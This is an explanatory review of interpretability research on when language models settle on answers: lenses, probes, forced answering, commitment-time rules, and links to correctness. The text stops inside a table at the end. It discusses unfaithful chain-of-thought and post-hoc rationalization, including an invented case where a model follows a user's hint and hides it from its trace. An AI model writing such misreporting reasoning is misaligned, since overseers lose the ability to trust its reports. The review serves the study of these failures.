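# When a language model settles on its answer, and what the timing says about its reliability

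## How a model's answer can be read before it is given

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Given a question, it usually writes some reasoning before its answer. Researchers can often get the answer earlier, either by reading it from the network's internal state or by interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer at once. From some point on, the answer they get matches the model's final answer and no longer changes. This state is called commitment, and the commitment time is the layer, token or reasoning step where it begins, under a stated measuring rule.

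When a model settles on its answer very early, the timing might indicate whether the answer is likely to be right. It might also indicate whether the reasoning that follows still affects the answer or only justifies it. Measuring when a model commits takes little effort compared with checking answers by hand, so a dependable link between the timing and either of these would be valuable.

### Tokens, layers and traces

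Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257. Its largest version turns each token into a list of 1,600 numbers and passes the list through 48 layers, each of which modifies it. This running list is the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The writing is done by addition, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models:

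h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's position separately and often retrieves facts. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs through all the layers again for the next one.

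A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use the trace as working memory.

Computation therefore runs along two dimensions, and the model settles on its answer at some point along each. Within a single token, that point is a layer, and the number of layers is fixed. Across the trace, it is a token or reasoning step, and the model can add more of these for as long as it keeps writing. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a standard model can extend its deliberation beyond its number of layers only by writing intermediate results down and reading them back. The answer can easily come late on one dimension and early on the other. A model may need forty sentences to work out a sum, and then, at the token where it states the result, rank that result first from an early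 layer because it only has to copy it from the text above.

### Reading the answer with a lens

The unembedding step normally runs once, after the last layer. nostalgebraist's idea was to run it after every layer, and the result, the logit lens, is a method for turning a middle layer's state into a prediction over words:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies anyway before its output. *PatchLens*, a guide for lay readers, puts the question behind it as what the model would choose "if the model had to commit to a prediction right now" (*PatchLens*, 2026). In GPT-2 the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right kind, and the top guess often reached its final value well before layer 48.

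The model's final guess sometimes reached the top only in later layers. After the words "model with 175", some middle layers ranked "million" first, and later layers replaced it with a comma (the real text had "billion"). In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" surfaced only in the very last layers, although the model could have copied it from earlier in the passage. Because later layers may replace a word that ranks first, a reading counts as commitment only if the word stays first in the layers that follow.

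The logit lens needs access to the model's internals but no training. It assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format the output step expects, and that assumption fails badly for some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was so biased toward some words that its average prediction differed from the model's real one by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of a small and a very large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits. When the assumption fails, the lens will tend to date commitment too late, since the answer may be present long before the lens can decode it.

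Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned translation in front of the same step:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

with a separate matrix A and constant b for each layer. Training adjusts A and b until the output matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. The correct answer plays no part in this, which removes one incentive for the lens to learn things the model has not. How much the translation matters is plain from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), where it raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from about 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. In the paper's worked example, in which a model continues a phrase about the "best of times" with "worst", the circuit behind the completion became visible six layers earlier. The model was the same in both readings.

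The tuned lens can err in the other direction. It learns to anticipate the output, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that it does this too well. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then recall its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward and ranked "Mars" far down its list. In the earliest layers, its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every input. Such a reading reflects what models usually say next, so when the answer is a common one, the model could seem to have settled on it extremely early. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that very frequent words dominate the tuned lens's top guesses in early layers, while the logit lens mostly gives rarer words for the same layers.

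Gurnee and colleagues propose a third instrument, the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an internal state tends to make the model say now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It recovered intermediate steps such as "Mars" better than the other two instruments, but it was the worst of the three at matching the model's next token through most of the network. It is therefore better suited to studying what a model is computing than to finding when it settles on its final answer.

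### Reading the answer with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers inside the network, to predict some property they have labels for. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. To find when a model commits to an answer, researchers use its own final answer, say option B, as the label. Other probes predict whether an answer is correct, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that finds information about correctness in specific layers. The two targets need separate probes because one that perfectly predicts that the model will choose B may be useless for predicting whether B is correct.

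Whether a probe can predict a model's answer can depend on the probe's design. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at every layer and token while two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answered multiple-choice questions. Linear probes, which use one token at a time, predicted the final answer at close to chance. An attention probe, which combines all the tokens so far using learned weights, succeeded on the same traces. If the team had tried only linear probes, they could have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer.

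High accuracy can be misleading, because a powerful enough probe may work out the answer from traces of the question instead of finding one the model has formed. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control task, in which the probe has to learn random labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, called selectivity, indicates how much the activations contributed. Even when selectivity is high, the model may never use the information. Researchers can test for use by deleting the direction the probe reads and checking whether the output changes. A change is evidence that the information mattered, but no change is only weak evidence that it didn't, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

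### Forcing an answer

In the third method, forced answering, a researcher cuts the trace short and makes the model answer from what it has written so far, without examining the model's internals. The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which called it early answering. The researchers sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks and cut each trace after every sentence, starting from no reasoning. At each cut, they took the model's most likely answer and compared it with the answer after the full trace. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

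Those traces averaged four sentences. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study current reasoning models. After each sentence of the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning phase, followed by the opening words of an answer. This yields one answer per sentence, so they can look for the last change. The researcher only needs to be able to put text into the model's turn, but each answer requires another run.

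It is harder to know what the interruption itself does. The forced answer takes a few more passes through the whole network, and the model may do part of the work during those passes, in which case the answer did not exist before someone asked for it. The interruption also makes the model answer at a point where it would not have stopped by itself. Boppana and colleagues suggest this as one reason why forced answering did worse relative to probes in smaller models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) adds that a request for the answer alone may set off different processing from a request for reasoning. The readings are also noisy. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues counted about three brief flips per trace, where the answer changed for at most three sentences and then went back.

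Probes and forced answering go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. Boppana and colleagues ran both on the same traces, along with a separate language model that was given only the written text and identified when the text indicated an answer. Adding this third method lets researchers measure the lead, which is the number of tokens between commitment and the first point where the answer can be read in the text.

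### Three things reliability can mean

A reliable response could be one with a correct answer. It could be one with a faithful trace, where faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reports what actually produced the answer. Or it could be one free of post-hoc rationalization, meaning reasoning written to support an answer chosen beforehand on other grounds. An invented case shows how far these come apart. Someone asks a model whether 391 is a prime number. (It is not: 17 × 23 = 391.)

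- The model tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, stops too soon and answers "prime". The answer is wrong, but the trace is faithful, and the model rationalized nothing.
- The model writes that 17 × 20 is 350, a slip, and still arrives at 391 and "not prime", because its internal calculation never used the written figure. The answer is correct and nothing was fixed in advance, yet the trace misreports how the answer came about.
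- The user mentions that a teacher says 391 is not prime. The model settles on that because of the remark, then writes out the factors and leaves the teacher out. The answer is correct, the trace is unfaithful and the factoring is a rationalization.
- With the same remark in the prompt, the model writes that it is going with the teacher's view and will now look for supporting factors. This is still rationalization, and the trace is faithful about it.

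A model may also have the factors of 391 stored from training, settle on its answer at once, and then write the factors down. It would have committed to its answer before the first word of its trace, but for exactly the reasons the trace gives. Forced answering could not distinguish this model from the one that followed the teacher.

Papers in this field use "post-hoc" and "faithful" in different ways. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc whenever it comes after the conclusion is established, on whatever grounds, and they say explicitly that such reasoning can still be faithful. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes three senses of faithfulness: temporal (whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable), logical (whether the written premises entail the answer) and causal (whether the visible steps caused the internal computation). Its forced-answering measure captures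 only the temporal sense. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) uses the logical sense, and its manual review of shortened traces has a category for correct answers that the reasoning left in the trace does not support.

### AUROC and correlation

AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. If the score is commitment time, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a later commitment time than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to have the later times. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompts with a planted instruction to print a wrong answer. One detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on a set of yes-or-no questions and 0.64 on a set of science questions. AUROC doesn't depend on how common each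 group is, so when errors are rare, a score with an AUROC of 0.9 may still flag mostly right answers.

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the orderings of two quantities agree. Belrose and colleagues used it to compare the layer at which a model's top prediction stopped changing with how late in training the model had fixed its answer to the same question. With the tuned lens, the correlation was 0.66 on questions about everyday physical situations and 0.16 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a task about duplicate questions, it was positive with the tuned lens (0.585) but negative with the logit lens (−0.340).

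### Haste or an easy question

On one view, early commitment is a warning, because an answer fixed before the reasoning starts cannot have benefited from it and must rest on something else, perhaps a hint in the prompt or a superficial resemblance to a familiar question. Datta and colleagues similarly describe the text after the last change of answer as possible post-decision explanation. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* applies this view in its metric, which gives a trace a faithfulness score of 0 whenever the model reaches the same answer without it, so a trace from the model that had memorized the factors of 391 would also score 0.

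The rival expectation is that early commitment marks an easy question whose answer the model has learned well. Belrose and colleagues note that early exit, the practice of stopping the computation once the answer seems settled, relies on easy examples converging in early layers. Lanham and colleagues varied addition problems from 2 numbers to 16 and found that reasoning changed the answer less often when the problem was easier or the model was larger. A large model's immediate answer to 264 + 964 seems to reflect an easy question rather than a prejudice. Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer almost from the start of the reasoning trace on questions that mainly call for recall. On graduate-level science questions, their readings began near chance and improved as the trace went on.

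Early answers should be wrong more often than late ones under the first expectation, and right more often under the second. Both could hold in the same data. If most early answers are to easy questions and a few are hasty, a plain comparison of early with late answers will make early commitment look safe and hide the hasty cases in the average. Separating the two effects requires comparing questions of similar difficulty on which the model settles at different times. The expectations conflict less directly over faithfulness, because a model can reliably produce the right answer and still write a trace that misreports where the answer came from.

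## What counts as the moment of commitment

To compare answers that a model settles on early with those it settles on late, researchers need to identify the point at which it settled on each one. They use different rules for this, which can give different points for the same measurements. Suppose a model writes nine sentences of reasoning about a multiple-choice question. A researcher makes the model answer before the first sentence (step 0) and after every sentence, and each time records the probability it gives to the option it picks.

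| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | C | B | B | D | D | D | D | D |
| Confidence | .40 | .45 | .50 | .48 | .55 | .52 | .60 | .85 | .86 | .90 |

The model ends on D. Depending on the rule, it committed to D at step 5, 6, 7 or 9.

### Four dates for one trajectory

Datta and colleagues look for the last place where two neighbouring answers differ. If Aᵢ is the forced answer after step i, the last switch is

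t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

In the example, t* is 4 because the model still answers B after step 4 but answers D after step 5. Since t* marks the step before the change, commitment begins at step 5. If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention and commitment begins at step 0, before any reasoning. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* expresses the same idea as a proportion of the trace, which here would be 5/9, or 0.56. Neither version takes confidence into account, so commitment begins at step 5 even though D's probability there is 0.52, lower than B's at step 4.

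One stray reading can move this date a long way. If the model had answered C at step 8 and gone back to D at step 9, the last switch would put commitment at step 9. Datta and colleagues therefore also use a hold-for-k rule, which accepts a new answer only once it has appeared k times in a row:

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ if the last k answers all equal Aᵢ; otherwise Ãᵢ = Ãᵢ₋₁

With k = 2, the rule drops the lone C at step 2 and counts D as the answer from step 6. A stray C at step 8 would no longer affect the result. The rule delays commitment by k − 1 steps on a clean trajectory, but it can move it much earlier on a noisy one. The second effect seems to be larger in practice, at least on multiple-choice questions, where smoothing raised the average amount of text after the final switch from 555 to 867 tokens for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

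Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, go by confidence instead. With pᵢ for the model's confidence at step i, they place commitment at the largest single jump:

i* = the step i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In the example, confidence rises by 0.25 at step 7 and by no more than 0.08 at any other step, so the rule dates the commitment to step 7. The rule suits traces in which confidence stays near its starting level and then jumps to its final one, a pattern Scalena and colleagues found in the model they examined for it. But the formula doesn't depend on which answer gained the confidence. If the model had given C at step 2 with a confidence of 0.80, the largest jump would be there, and the rule would date the commitment to step 2 even though the model drops C one sentence later.

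To catch such cases, they also label every step, using a threshold halfway between the first and the last confidence (0.65 in the example). A step above this threshold counts as a final guess if its answer matches the last one and as a mid-guess if it doesn't. They discard many traces, keeping only those where the model answers wrongly without reasoning and the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Such a trace is very unlikely to end in a wrong answer, so the resulting commitment times cannot be used to compare right answers with wrong ones.

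*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest of the four definitions. It dates commitment to the first point where the eventual answer leads by a set margin, provided that answer then stays in the lead until it appears. The rule was defined for yes-or-no questions, with a margin equivalent to a probability of about 0.88. Applied loosely to the four-option example, it gives step 9. A threshold of 0.80 would give step 7, and one of 0.50 would give step 5, so the threshold alone can move the date from the middle of the trace to its last sentence.

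*Drop the Act* brings in the correct answer. Its commitment point is the first step at which the forced answer is right:

c = min { t : the forced answer after step t is correct }

If D is correct, this definition gives the same step as the last-switch rule. If C is correct, the model counts as committing at step 2, although it abandons C immediately and ends up wrong. If A is correct, it never commits. The definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to train models to stop writing once they could answer correctly. But it can't be used to test whether early commitment predicts errors, because the commitment step already depends on which answer is correct.

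Across layers, the usual choice is prediction depth, which is the last-switch rule with layers in place of sentences:

prediction depth = min { ℓ : the top prediction at every layer from ℓ onward is the final one }

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) treats prediction depth, the layer at which the top prediction settles, as the point where a language model commits to its answer. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) applies the same idea to models that make predictions from tables of data, and reports that confidence and internal representations can keep changing after the top prediction has settled. A low prediction depth is therefore no evidence that the later layers did nothing.

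### A clock for yes-or-no answers

Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure commitment without training a probe or forcing an answer. Their main experiments use Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which fills in a five-line template. When asked whether a + b + c + d is even, the model writes the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Because the format is fixed, a simple program can find the exact token at which the verdict becomes readable. They call this token the answer onset.

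At every token before the onset, they calculate how probable each verdict would be if it came next. The model doesn't generate anything for this. The researchers feed it the words of a verdict and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to them. If an answer has several accepted wordings, they add up the probabilities of the wordings:

S(answer) = log Σ p(wording | text so far)

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

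The difference δ is a log-odds. At δ = 0 the two answers are equally probable. At δ = 2, "yes" has 88.1% of their combined probability, and at δ = −2 "no" does. Since δ comes directly from the model's output probabilities, it avoids the risk that a probe has learned to solve the problem by itself. It does depend on how the researchers word the answers. When they scored bare labels instead of the full verdict line, the favoured answer differed at up to 11% of the positions.

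Commitment time and lead then follow:

commitment time = min { t < onset : δ favours the final answer at t, |δ| ≥ 2 at t, and δ favours the final answer at every token from t to the onset }

lead = onset − commitment time

The preference has to last after the moment of commitment, but it can weaken. If δ falls from 3 to 1, the moment of commitment stays the same, but if δ crosses zero, the preference has reversed and the moment of commitment has to be set later.

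The researchers ran the parity task in its basic form, with a reworded prompt, and with "affirmative" and "negative" in place of "yes" and "no". In a fourth condition, the model had to decide whether a + b is greater than c + d.

| Condition | Trajectories | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, basic form | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
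| Parity, reworded prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Parity, other answer words | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The model committed before the onset in every parity trajectory and in 62 of the 64 comparisons. Raising the threshold from 2 to 8, which requires near certainty, still left mean leads of 14 to 21 tokens. Two Qwen2.5 models and GLM-4-9B also committed before the onset, though for two of these three models the researchers had to make the program that detects the verdict in the reworded version less strict.

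It is less clear how much a lead of 17 tokens means. The mean leads are well above the medians, which are only 9 or 10 tokens in the parity conditions. The template also has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a human reader would know the answer several tokens before the program detects it. By a rough count, the model finishes writing the total about ten tokens before the verdict, and the parity is obvious from the total. Much of the lead on parity questions may therefore be the time it takes to fill in the rest of the template. The stricter rerun, which used templates designed to suit the detection program, is consistent with this. Its leads stayed above zero but shrank to 3.5 tokens in the basic version. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating any particular number as a property of the model.

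The more obvious test, restarting the model from each token to see which answer it reaches, can't show when the model commits in this study because the study uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. A model restarted at any point in its own output is in the same state as before, so it picks the same next tokens and reaches the same verdict. The test would therefore date commitment to the beginning of every trajectory, whatever was happening inside the model. Scoring the two verdicts avoids this problem because "no" gets a probability even when the model is about to write something else. Forced answering avoids it by inserting words that weren't in the model's original output.

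### Commitment to wrong answers

δ measures which answer the model is heading for, and that answer can be false. The model made no mistakes on the parity questions, so the evidence comes from the comparison task, where it got 10 of 64 wrong. In 8 of those 10 it had committed to the wrong answer before writing it, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. The other two never reached the threshold and stayed there.

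The 54 correct trajectories had a mean lead of 32.9 tokens, so right answers settled earlier than wrong ones. Their median lead was 36 tokens, nearly the length of the whole output, which means the model typically favoured the right answer before it had added anything up. In the wrong trajectories, the favoured answer changed 5.5 times on average, compared with 0.7 in the correct ones, and the final margin was less than half as large (6.2 compared with 13.8).

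This fits the view that early commitment marks an easy question. Sums that are far apart can be compared at a glance, while close ones require addition and leave more room for error. The study does not separate the trajectories by how close the sums were. It also has only eight committed errors, all from one model on one task, and the stricter rerun adds none because the model answered everything in it correctly. The eight errors do show that a model can have a stable preference with a comfortable margin and still answer wrongly.

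### Three signals, three layers

Even with a fixed rule for identifying the moment of commitment, researchers must still choose which signal to apply it to. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small language models a question and two documents that contradict each other, such as one dating Ireland's independence to 1922 and another to 1985. The models often answer from one document without mentioning the conflict. Assefa and Cho wanted to know where inside the network a model chooses which document to follow.

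On 30 such questions, three signals of the model's choice appeared at different depths in a 24-layer version of Qwen3.5. The difference in log-probability between the first words of the two candidate answers, measured with the logit lens, had a median onset at layer 4.5. The median was layer 11 for a signal from a small set of MLP neurons whose activity predicts the chosen document, and layer 15 for a signal from attention alone. The measured moment of commitment therefore depends on the signal used, ranging from about a fifth of the way through the network to well past the middle.

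Assefa and Cho conclude that the preference between the two words exists before the neurons register it. That is plausible, but the earliest figure is somewhat doubtful. With only two candidates, a meaningless signal would point to the eventual winner in about half of all cases, and some of those would look like very early onsets unless the rule required a margin. Assefa and Cho describe this analysis only briefly and don't define an onset, so it is hard to tell whether layer 4.5 marks a stable preference or just the first sign of one. A claim that a model commits "by layer 5" or "by layer 15" is hard to interpret unless we know which signal was measured and what rule defined commitment.

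### Dating in hindsight and detecting live

Rules that look for a lasting answer can only be applied once the trace is complete. At step 5 of the invented example, nobody can know that the switch to D will be the last. Hold-for-k smoothing uses only past answers, so it can run while the model is writing, but it can't rule out another switch. Stopping as soon as two forced answers agree would yield B at step 1. Stopping at a confidence of 0.50 would yield C at step 2. Waiting for three identical answers would yield D at step 7, but only because B happened not to come up three times in a row.

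Zhang and colleagues tested a live rule of this sort. It stopped at the first token where |δ| was at least 2 and the last three available readings favoured the same answer. On the parity questions, the answer at that point matched the model's final answer 51 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. The rule fired almost at the first token. In the basic version, it fired an average of 42.9 tokens before the onset, and the output up to the onset averaged 43.1 tokens. Only one reading is available at the first token, so the requirement that three agree has no effect there. The model may lean strongly towards one answer before it has computed the total that determines the correct one. On the comparison task, where its early leanings were usually right, the same rule matched the final answer 95% of the time.

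The researchers found a better rule in the stricter rerun. They tuned the threshold, the number of agreeing readings and a minimum progress through the output on some trajectories, then tested the rule on others, where it matched the final answer in 90 to 100% of cases. All the tuned rules required the output to be at least 35% complete, and at least 65% in the parity conditions. That requirement is easy to apply to a five-line form but much harder to apply to open-ended reasoning, because its length isn't known in advance.

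Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, studied live detection on long mathematical reasoning. They saved complete traces and made the model answer at intervals along them, so they could replay any stopping rule on the same text. One rule stopped a trace when three of these forced answers in a row agreed and contained no hedging words such as "wait". In 1,500 traces from one model on competition-style problems, 50.5% of the answers at that point were correct, compared with 90.7% when the model finished. In 736 of the traces, the model repeated an answer and later abandoned it, and 84% of those traces still ended correctly.

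They then tried 3,520 variants of the agreement rule on two models and three sets of problems. The most cautious target they had set in advance was to save at least 10% of the tokens while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy. No variant met that target or either of the two looser ones. Requiring more agreement helped only to a limited extent. When a rule required 12 identical answers, 10.6% of its stops still came at an answer the model would later have changed, and in 155 of those 216 cases the change would have corrected a mistake. Requiring 30 identical answers lowered the share only to 7.2% and saved only 8% of the tokens.

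Stopping based on confidence did better. DEER, an existing method that stops when the model is confident enough in a trial answer at a natural break in the reasoning, saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.3 points. But this may depend on the problems. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tried confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and requirements of one to eight identical answers in a row, and found no setting that both kept failures low and saved much. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, even strict confidence thresholds led to many failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the settings with low failure rates saved little.

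Probes can also detect commitment without hindsight. Scalena and colleagues trained one to recognize from activations when a model has reached its final guess. On held-out problems like those in its training data, it fired too early in 2 to 16% of traces, depending on the model, and in up to 21% on other kinds of problems. At best, it identified the exact sentence in 27% of traces. That may be accurate enough for saving tokens, where a delay of a few sentences matters little, but in a study that relates commitment time to the model's errors, the probe's mistakes would make some of the commitment times wrong.

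### Decodable, preferred, fixed and causal

Much of the confusion about commitment comes from running together four different facts about an answer.

An answer is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes to recover the carries between columns as a model did addition. The probes worked about as well at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, as they did later. Dalton then replaced activations with those from a matched problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer in a predictable way. The predicted change didn't occur in any of 64 test pairs. A more elaborate method, which learns what part of the activations to swap, produced the predicted answer in 1.6%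 of pairs for an early training stage of the model and 12.5% for the final one. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place, but the probes' success alone gives no reason to think that the model uses the decoded carries to calculate its answer.

The model *prefers* an answer if it gives that answer the highest probability when it has to choose. Forced answers and δ both measure this, but early in a trace the result can depend on how the researcher words the request. Mo and colleagues put two differently worded requests for an answer at the same points in the same traces. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. A model that had already settled on an answer should have given the same one both times, so many early forced answers are probably improvised. Two annotators also reviewed 134 cases in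 which repeated forced answers agreed on the same wrong answer, and judged that the model had really settled on it in only a quarter of them.

A preference is *fixed* if it stays the same until the final answer, so we can identify it only in hindsight. In the invented trajectory, the model's preference for B at step 4 is not fixed, but its preference for D at step 5 is. Even with a fixed preference, the answer could still have changed if the model had continued differently. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers that one model had written after its commitment point, the final answer changed in 28% of runs.

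Finally, a preference is *causal* if changing it changes what the model says next. Assefa and Cho have the most direct evidence for this. They found a direction in the activations that separates answers taken from the first document from answers taken from the second, and pushed the model along it as it began to answer. In 200 trials, the strongest push toward the second document switched 41 answers to that document and one away from it. Pushing the other way switched 35 answers to the first document and one away from it. Pushing along a random direction had almost no effect. In a second model, Gemma 3 1B, the effect was much weaker, with 28 switches in 960 trials compared with 2 for a random direction.

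Zhang and colleagues tried similar interventions on δ, but none changed a final answer. The strongest moved δ in the intended direction 68% of the time, but by only 0.115 on average, when the typical distance to the tipping point was about 2.6. That shift was too small to show whether the preference controls the verdict. The 17 to 31 tokens of lead therefore measure how early the model has a stable preference of its own, but whether that preference produces the answer that follows is still an open question.

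## Whether the layer of commitment predicts errors

If early commitment is a sign that a question is easy, a model should settle on right answers in earlier layers than wrong ones. This takes little work to test, because a single pass through the network gives a prediction at every layer and a multiple-choice dataset comes with the correct answers. Researchers first found the pattern in image classifiers, where it was clear. It is much weaker in language models, and some studies find that a model settles at nearly the same layer regardless of the question.

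### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth as a measure of how hard an image is for a particular network. At each layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar activations and used the most common label among them in place of a lens's top prediction. If this label matches the network's final label for the raw pixels and at every later layer, the depth is 0.

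They trained three types of network on four sets of small images. Prediction depth was low for clear, typical images and high for confusing or mislabelled ones. They also trained 250 networks per dataset, each on a different random 90% of the images, and recorded how each network labelled the images it hadn't seen. Labels that settled in early layers were more often correct. An image's prediction depth in one network also predicted how consistently 24 other networks would label it.

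Early settling was a better sign that the networks would agree than that they were right. When an image settled early, nearly all the networks gave it the same label, but for some images that label was wrong. This suggests that early answers are the ones training produces reliably. When the image labels used in training are mostly correct, those answers are usually right. In a language model, a popular misconception might settle just as early as a well-known fact.

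### Early exit and overturned answers

Engineers have used the same regularity to save computation. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) describes a language model that can stop at a different layer for each token. The model is trained to minimize a weighted average of the prediction errors of all L layers, with layer i weighted by i/(1 + 2 + … + L), so that the middle layers learn to predict words without making the last layer's predictions worse. The goal is to preserve the full model's output, which happens if every token chosen at an early layer matches the full model's token.

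A successful early exit shows only that the skipped layers would not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong. Suppose a model's final answers are correct on 60% of questions and its early answers match them on 95%. Then between 55% and 65% of the early answers are correct, and on at least 35% of questions the model exits early with the same wrong answer it would have given at the end.

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018), an earlier paper on image classifiers, tested a network with six extra classifiers along its depth. At least one of the six gave the right label for 71% of the test images. Stopping at the first right label for each image would have cut the average computation by 43%. But the paper points out that this would require a perfect way to tell right labels from wrong ones. With such a method, there would be no need to use commitment time to find errors.

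Later layers can also change a right answer to a wrong one. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave language models prompts containing worked examples with false labels. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell, as if the models had worked out the right answer and then copied the false labels. Disabling only the attention heads in the late layers restored almost as much accuracy as skipping those layers, while disabling the late MLPs did much less. These attention heads attend to the examples in the prompt, which is presumably how the false labels affect the answer. Prediction depth would count such errors as late commitments because the answer last changes near the end, even though the model had the right answer earlier.

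### Right and wrong answers in five language models

The most direct test in language models is *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, which used the tuned lens on five models: Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. The questions came from 11 multiple-choice datasets. Some datasets had several versions, such as with and without a supporting passage, for a total of 17 question sets. The models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning.

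At each layer, the researchers converted the scores of the option letters into probabilities and averaged the probability of the model's eventual choice, separately for questions it got right and wrong. The two curves were almost the same. They rose steeply at the same layers, but the curve for wrong answers levelled off somewhat lower. Prediction depths also peaked at the same layers in both groups. The researchers treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model was uncertain, so they conclude that models settle on an answer at certain layers largely regardless of uncertainty.

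They also calculated the correlation between prediction depth and wrong answers for every model on every question set. A positive correlation means that wrong answers tended to settle later than correct ones.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Above 0.3 (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.010 | 0.480 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.047 | 0.363 | 0.23 | 5 |
| Vicuna-13B | −0.045 | 0.408 | 0.16 | 1 |
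| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.168 | 0.484 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | −0.083 | 0.464 | 0.25 | 8 |

The paper's text describes 97% of these correlations as positive and 80% as below 0.3, but in its own list of 85 values, 81 are positive (95%) and only 58 are below 0.3 (68%). The first difference is trivial, but the second means that nearly a third of the correlations are 0.3 or higher, rather than a fifth. Three of the four negative values come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the fourth comes from Vicuna-13B on everyday knowledge.

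### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation is hard to judge by itself, but under simple assumptions it converts into an AUROC. Suppose that there are as many wrong answers as right ones, and that prediction depth follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. If d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, then

r = d / √(d² + 4), so d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

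AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For r = 0.3, d is 0.63 and the AUROC is 0.67.

| Correlation | Distance d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
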